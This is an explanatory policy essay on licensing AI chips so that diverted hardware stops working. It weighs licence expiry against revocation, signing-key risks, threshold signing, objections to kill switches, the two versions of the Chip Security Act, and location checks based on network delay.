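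A stolen signing key is also more dangerous if it signs revocation lists than if it signs licences. The thief could add every chip to the list, and chips that update automatically would stop working within a day. With the licence key, a thief could license chips that shouldn't be licensed, but could not shorten a licence that a chip already holds.

The list's main advantage is that one signature covers any number of chips. A daily list needs 365 signatures a year, while licences need at least one signature per chip at every renewal.

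### Licences for a fleet of 100,000 chips

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips with dated licences and renews each licence halfway through its life. For 30-day licences, the authority has to sign

100,000 × 365 ÷ 15 ≈ 2.4 million licences a year.

The table compares three lengths. The average assumes that diversions are equally likely at any time between renewals, and the last column assumes that a chip would otherwise be useful for five years.

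| Licence length | Longest use after diversion | Average use after diversion | Renewal margin | Signatures a year | Longest use as a share of five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7 days | 5.3 days | 3.5 days | 10.4 million | 0.4% |
| 30 days | 30 days | 22.5 days | 15 days | 2.4 million | 1.6% |
| 90 days | 90 days | 67.5 days | 45 days | 0.8 million | 4.9% |

These figures assume that the authority refuses the first renewal after the diversion. If it keeps renewing the licence because nobody has noticed the diversion, the chip keeps working.

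At this scale, even with 7-day licences, the authority would sign only about one every three seconds, which takes little computing power. Deciding whether to sign is harder. Nobody could investigate 28,600 chips a day individually, so the authority would have to decide for a whole data centre at a time, or let software approve any chip that passes a set of checks.

The best length depends on what the licences are for. To discourage smuggling, 90 days may be short enough, since a buyer on the black market would get at most 5% of the use they hoped for. Seven-day licences would remove most of that 5%, but would leave the owner only half a week to fix a failed renewal. A nine-day stoppage like GlobalSign's in 2011 would shut down the whole fleet under 7-day licences, but no chips under 30-day licences.

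Letting licences expire is a slow way to halt many chips in an emergency. If the authority stops signing and renewals are evenly spread, chips with 90-day licences have between 45 and 90 days left, so a company could finish a six-week training run before any of its chips stopped. With 7-day licences, the first chips stop after 3.5 days and the last after 7. The renewal margin that protects owners from an outage is also the shortest delay before a refusal takes effect, so a licence long enough to give owners a long margin cannot also give the authority a fast stop.

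An authority could set different licence lengths for different buyers. CNAS suggested starting with firmware licences on exports to places where the risk of diversion is high. Data centres there might get 30-day licences, while data centres with frequent inspections might get 90-day ones.

### What licences issued in advance do to exposure

Petrie suggests letting a chip store several licences so that it does not stop unnecessarily. Each spare also delays the effect of a refusal.

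Let L be the length of one licence and k the number of spares. If a metered chip has just started a licence when someone diverts it, it can run for

(k + 1) × L.

A chip with a 7-day licence and 12 spares can run for 91 days, which is slightly worse than a single 90-day licence. Renewing a metered licence early has a similar effect, because the new licence adds to the unused part of the old one. A chip that receives a new 7-day licence when the old one is half used can run for 10.5 days.

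Dated licences add less if they overlap. If each starts half a lifetime after the one before, the last one ends after

L × (1 + k/2),

which is 49 days for the same 12 spares. If all the licences have the same end date, spares add nothing.

The authority could sign 12 weeks of licences in advance and leave them with the chipmaker, which would release each one when it was due. A two-month outage at the authority would not stop any chips, and someone who diverted a chip would still have only the licence already on it. Topalovic and colleagues suggested a similar arrangement for pre-signed web certificates. The chipmaker would have to follow an order to stop releasing licences. Its servers would also become another target for thieves, although each stolen licence would work on only one chip.

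### What expiry leaves to revocation

Refusing a licence stops a chip only if the chip needs one from the authority. Refusal doesn't work if someone else can sign licences, if the firmware no longer checks them properly, or if the authority can't identify the chip.

Someone who steals the authority's private signing key can sign licences for any chip. The authority can't revoke the forged licences individually because it doesn't know about them, just as DigiNotar couldn't list all its fraudulent certificates. Instead, chips have to stop accepting any licence signed with that key. In Petrie's design, the matching public key is part of the firmware, so replacing it takes a firmware update, which the holder of a diverted chip has good reason to refuse.

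The authority can reduce this risk by copying the way CAs protect their root keys. It would keep a root key offline and put the public half in the chip's firmware. The root key would sign a 90-day certificate for a working key, and the working key would sign the licences. If a thief copied the working key on day 10, their forged licences would stop working by day 90. This works only if the chip keeps checking the certificate's expiry date while it runs. If it checked only when it loaded a licence, the thief could load one on day 89 that didn't expire for years.

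A metered chip with no clock can't check dates, but the certificate could limit the working key to a range of licence numbers. If a chip has used number 41 and the key can sign only up to 50, someone who steals the key can give the chip at most nine more licences. Nine of Petrie's example licences would run the chip for about 61 days. The chip would also need a limit on how many cycles each licence can allow.

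Neither expiry nor revocation helps if someone steals the root key or the chipmaker's firmware key. Chips would then need new firmware, and the authority would probably never regain control of chips whose holders refused to install it.

Suppose the chipmaker discovers a firmware flaw that exposes customers' data but does not affect the licence check. The authority can refuse to renew the licence of any chip whose attestation does not show the corrected firmware. With 30-day licences, every chip then has to update within 30 days or stop working. Browser makers have no such power over websites that run old software.

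If the flaw lets the owner skip the licence check, refusing a licence has no effect. Petrie points out that one faulty release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips whose rollback protection still accepts it. The chipmaker has to release a fix, and owners have to install it and raise the minimum version the chip accepts. Chips already in a smuggler's hands will not get the update.

The best defence is to find such flaws before release. Petrie recommends independent auditors and rewards for researchers who report flaws privately, because a chipmaker may care more about keeping costs low and not disturbing customers than about security. CNAS similarly proposed a public prize for finding security weaknesses in today's AI chips.

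**Distrusted device identities.** If someone extracts a chip's private attestation key, they can make another machine impersonate the chip. The impostor could be in an approved data centre in Singapore and report no problems while the real chip runs elsewhere. It could also falsely report that the chip has used up its licences, so that the authority issues more.

Revocation works well here because the people who check attestations want to know which ones are false. The authority can keep a list of compromised identities and check it before every renewal. Cloud customers can download the same list before trusting a chip with their data. Neither the authority nor the customers rely on the holder of a diverted chip to get the list.

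But the real chip's owner may have done nothing wrong, and refusing the licence would stop that chip too. The authority would need a way to inspect the chip and give it a new identity, much as Android's newer system lets phones obtain new attestation keys.

### Objections to chips that can be disabled

NVIDIA opposes both approaches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, published a post titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* Reber argued that a built-in off switch would be a permanent flaw outside the owner's control, which hackers and hostile governments could exploit. He contrasted it with software that customers choose to install. He also cited the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government design for encryption hardware with built-in official access. Researchers found security flaws in that design.

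Buyers abroad have the same worry. A few days before Reber's post, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. Buyers in friendly countries also have reason to hesitate before running hospitals or banks on hardware that needs another government's continuing approval.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that an attacker who learned to exploit the mechanism could use it against American government, military and business systems, because chipmakers sell the same chips in the US and allied countries as elsewhere. The attacker might locate the chips or disable them.

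These objections are strongest against a chip that obeys an "off" command, since an attacker who could forge the command could stop every connected chip at once. Offline licensing has no such command. An attacker who breaks into the licence authority can stop it from signing licences, but each chip keeps working until its current licence expires, so the authority has at least the renewal margin in which to recover.

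Licensing does not remove the danger, because the chip still contains code that can halt it. A bug in the licence check or a faulty clock could stop a whole fleet without any attack, much as an overlooked expiry date disabled most Firefox add-ons. Chips sold in the US would also contain the code unless the chipmaker permanently disabled it in them, and disabling it would give smugglers a reason to buy their chips there.

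The licence authority is a single point of failure even when nobody attacks it, because chips can't switch to another authority the way websites can switch CAs. If it loses its staff or funding, every chip that depends on it eventually stops working.

Coercion is the hardest objection to answer, because the authority would be using its power as the design allows. If one government alone signs the licences, it could threaten to withhold them from another country's companies to win a trade dispute. When Western CAs stopped serving Russian websites, Russia could create its own CA, but the owner of a licensed chip can't create a replacement authority. Shorter licences make the threat more effective, because a country would have at least 45 days to negotiate or find other hardware with 90-day licences, but might have only half a week with 7-day licences.

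### Safeguards and how far they go

**Shared signing.** Foster's four-of-six rule is one of several ways to divide the power to sign. Requiring more signatures makes it harder to license a diverted chip improperly, but easier for a few countries to cut off a legitimate owner. The table shows three rules for six signers. The last column assumes, for illustration, that each signer is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others.

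| Signatures required | Signers needed to license a diverted chip improperly | Signers needed to block a legitimate owner | Share of time when nobody can get a licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 | 2 | 5 | Almost none |
| 4 of 6 | 4 | 3 | 0.002% |
| 6 of 6 | 6 | 1 | 5.9% |

A single signer with the same reliability would be unavailable for about 88 hours a year, compared with about ten minutes under the four-of-six rule. Requiring all six to sign would be less reliable than having one signer, and would give each country a veto.

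The protection against coercion depends on who the six signers are. If three are close allies that act together, they can block any owner under the four-of-six rule. A buyer whose own government isn't a signer may see little difference between one foreign authority and six.

The 45-day margin of a 90-day licence would also give the owner time to deal with a mistake or a refusal. An authority that only enforces export controls could allow this margin, but it would be too long for one that wants to stop dangerous AI work within days.

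A chip could slow down when its licence expires, as RAND's report proposed. Suppose a chip with a five-year life runs at full speed for a 30-day licence, at half speed for the next 14 days, and at 1% after that. The 14 days equal 7 at full speed, and the remaining 1,782 days equal about 18. A smuggler would get the equivalent of about 55 days at full speed, or 3% of the chip's useful life, compared with 1.6% if the chip stopped completely when the licence expired.

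If chips ran at half speed for two weeks after their licence expired, a hospital could keep its most urgent work going while engineers fixed the failed renewal. At 1% of full speed, the chips would help only with small tasks, such as saving data or finding the fault. Reduced speed helps during a short outage but does little for an owner whose licence the authority has permanently refused to renew.

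An authority that refuses to renew a chip's licence should give a reason and leave the owner time to appeal. If the owner of a chip with a 30-day licence applies for renewal on day 15 and the authority refuses at once, the owner has 15 days before the licence expires. An appeal that takes a month would come too late. The authority could use 60-day licences, or issue 7-day licences until the appeal is over.

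If the authority suspected smuggling, temporary licences would be risky because each one would give the smuggler another week of use. The authority could issue them on condition that an inspector sees the chips, which an owner who still has the chips can arrange quickly. It could also publish its refusals, since outsiders can't otherwise tell a refusal from a technical failure. Publishing them would make it harder for a government to hide abuse of its power, though it would not prevent the abuse.

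Buyers might accept these risks if licensed chips came with better access. CNAS proposed relaxing some export restrictions for chipmakers that add security features, and Petrie thought a chipmaker might be able to sell licensed chips to customers whom the rules now exclude. That would appeal to buyers who otherwise couldn't get the chips, but an ally that can already buy them freely would take on a new dependency without gaining anything in return.

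### What Congress is considering

US legislation has moved towards finding diverted chips and away from disabling them, as two versions of the Chip Security Act show. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the earlier version, the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga offered the later one, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill.

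| | Senate bill, May 2025 | House text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What exported AI chips must have | A mechanism that verifies location | A way to verify whether someone has diverted them, such as audits, company attestations or location signals |
| Deadline for the requirement | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Power to disable chips | The Commerce Department must study ways to change how illicitly acquired chips function, and require any mechanism it finds appropriate | Nothing directs the department to require a kill switch or geofencing (limiting where a chip works) |
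| Changes to hardware | No exclusion | Nothing directs the department to require physical changes for location checks |

Under the Senate bill, the department would have studied the methods and could then have imposed one it approved of without another vote in Congress. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy therefore had some basis for concern, but it went too far when it described the study as, in effect, an order to install a kill switch, because the department could also have rejected the methods.

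The House text drops that part of the study and provides that the act can't be read as an instruction to require anything that may hinder a chip's function. Offline licensing appears to fall within this exclusion, because an unlicensed chip stops working. However, the text doesn't ban such licensing, since it leaves the department's powers under other laws intact and doesn't stop chipmakers from adding licences voluntarily.

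The House text would also provide some of what a licence authority needs. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. In its final rule, it could require companies to report chips whose checks fail to rule out diversion, after allowing reasonable time for repairs. If the act became law on 31 December 2026, that rule would be due by the end of 2027. The department would also have to assess possible improvements by the end of 2028, and could require them up to two years after finishing the assessment.

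The House committee passed the act in March by 42 votes to none, according to *Chip Security Act* (FastDemocracy, 2025). In July, Senate leaders included the act and two other chip bills in a package of changes to their own defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) reports significant opposition to all three from the technology industry. China's government also denounced them, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026).

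The other two bills deal with sales. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), the AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as capable as NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in other countries. The MATCH Act would restrict exports of chipmaking equipment. On 3 December, the Senate Banking chair gave the last approval that leaders needed to add all three bills to the final defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, and negotiators could still change what the Chip Security Act requires.

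NVIDIA is already expanding its own location checks. On 30 November it announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the US (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reported that NVIDIA also plans to apply new Commerce Department rules on remote access to GPU servers. The software covers more than 100,000 GPUs and estimates their location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). NVIDIA had not given a start date for the requirement.

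A trusted server can work out the maximum distance to a chip by sending it a random number and timing how long the chip takes to sign and return it. Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives two milliseconds after the number was sent, the chip can't be more than 300 km away. The holder can delay a reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer unless they have copied its key to another machine.

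Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that such location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That would be enough to show that a chip sent to Singapore has not gone to China, but perhaps not that it is still in Singapore, since the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is less than 20 miles away.

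Location checks shorten the time before someone notices a diversion, which is the part of the exposure window that neither revocation nor expiry shortens. They would be more effective if combined with licences. If the authority renewed a 30-day licence only after the chip passed a location check, a chip moved to China the day after a renewal would stop within 30 days, even if no inspector ever noticed it was gone. Under the House text, a failed check could lead to a report to the Commerce Department, but the chip would keep running.
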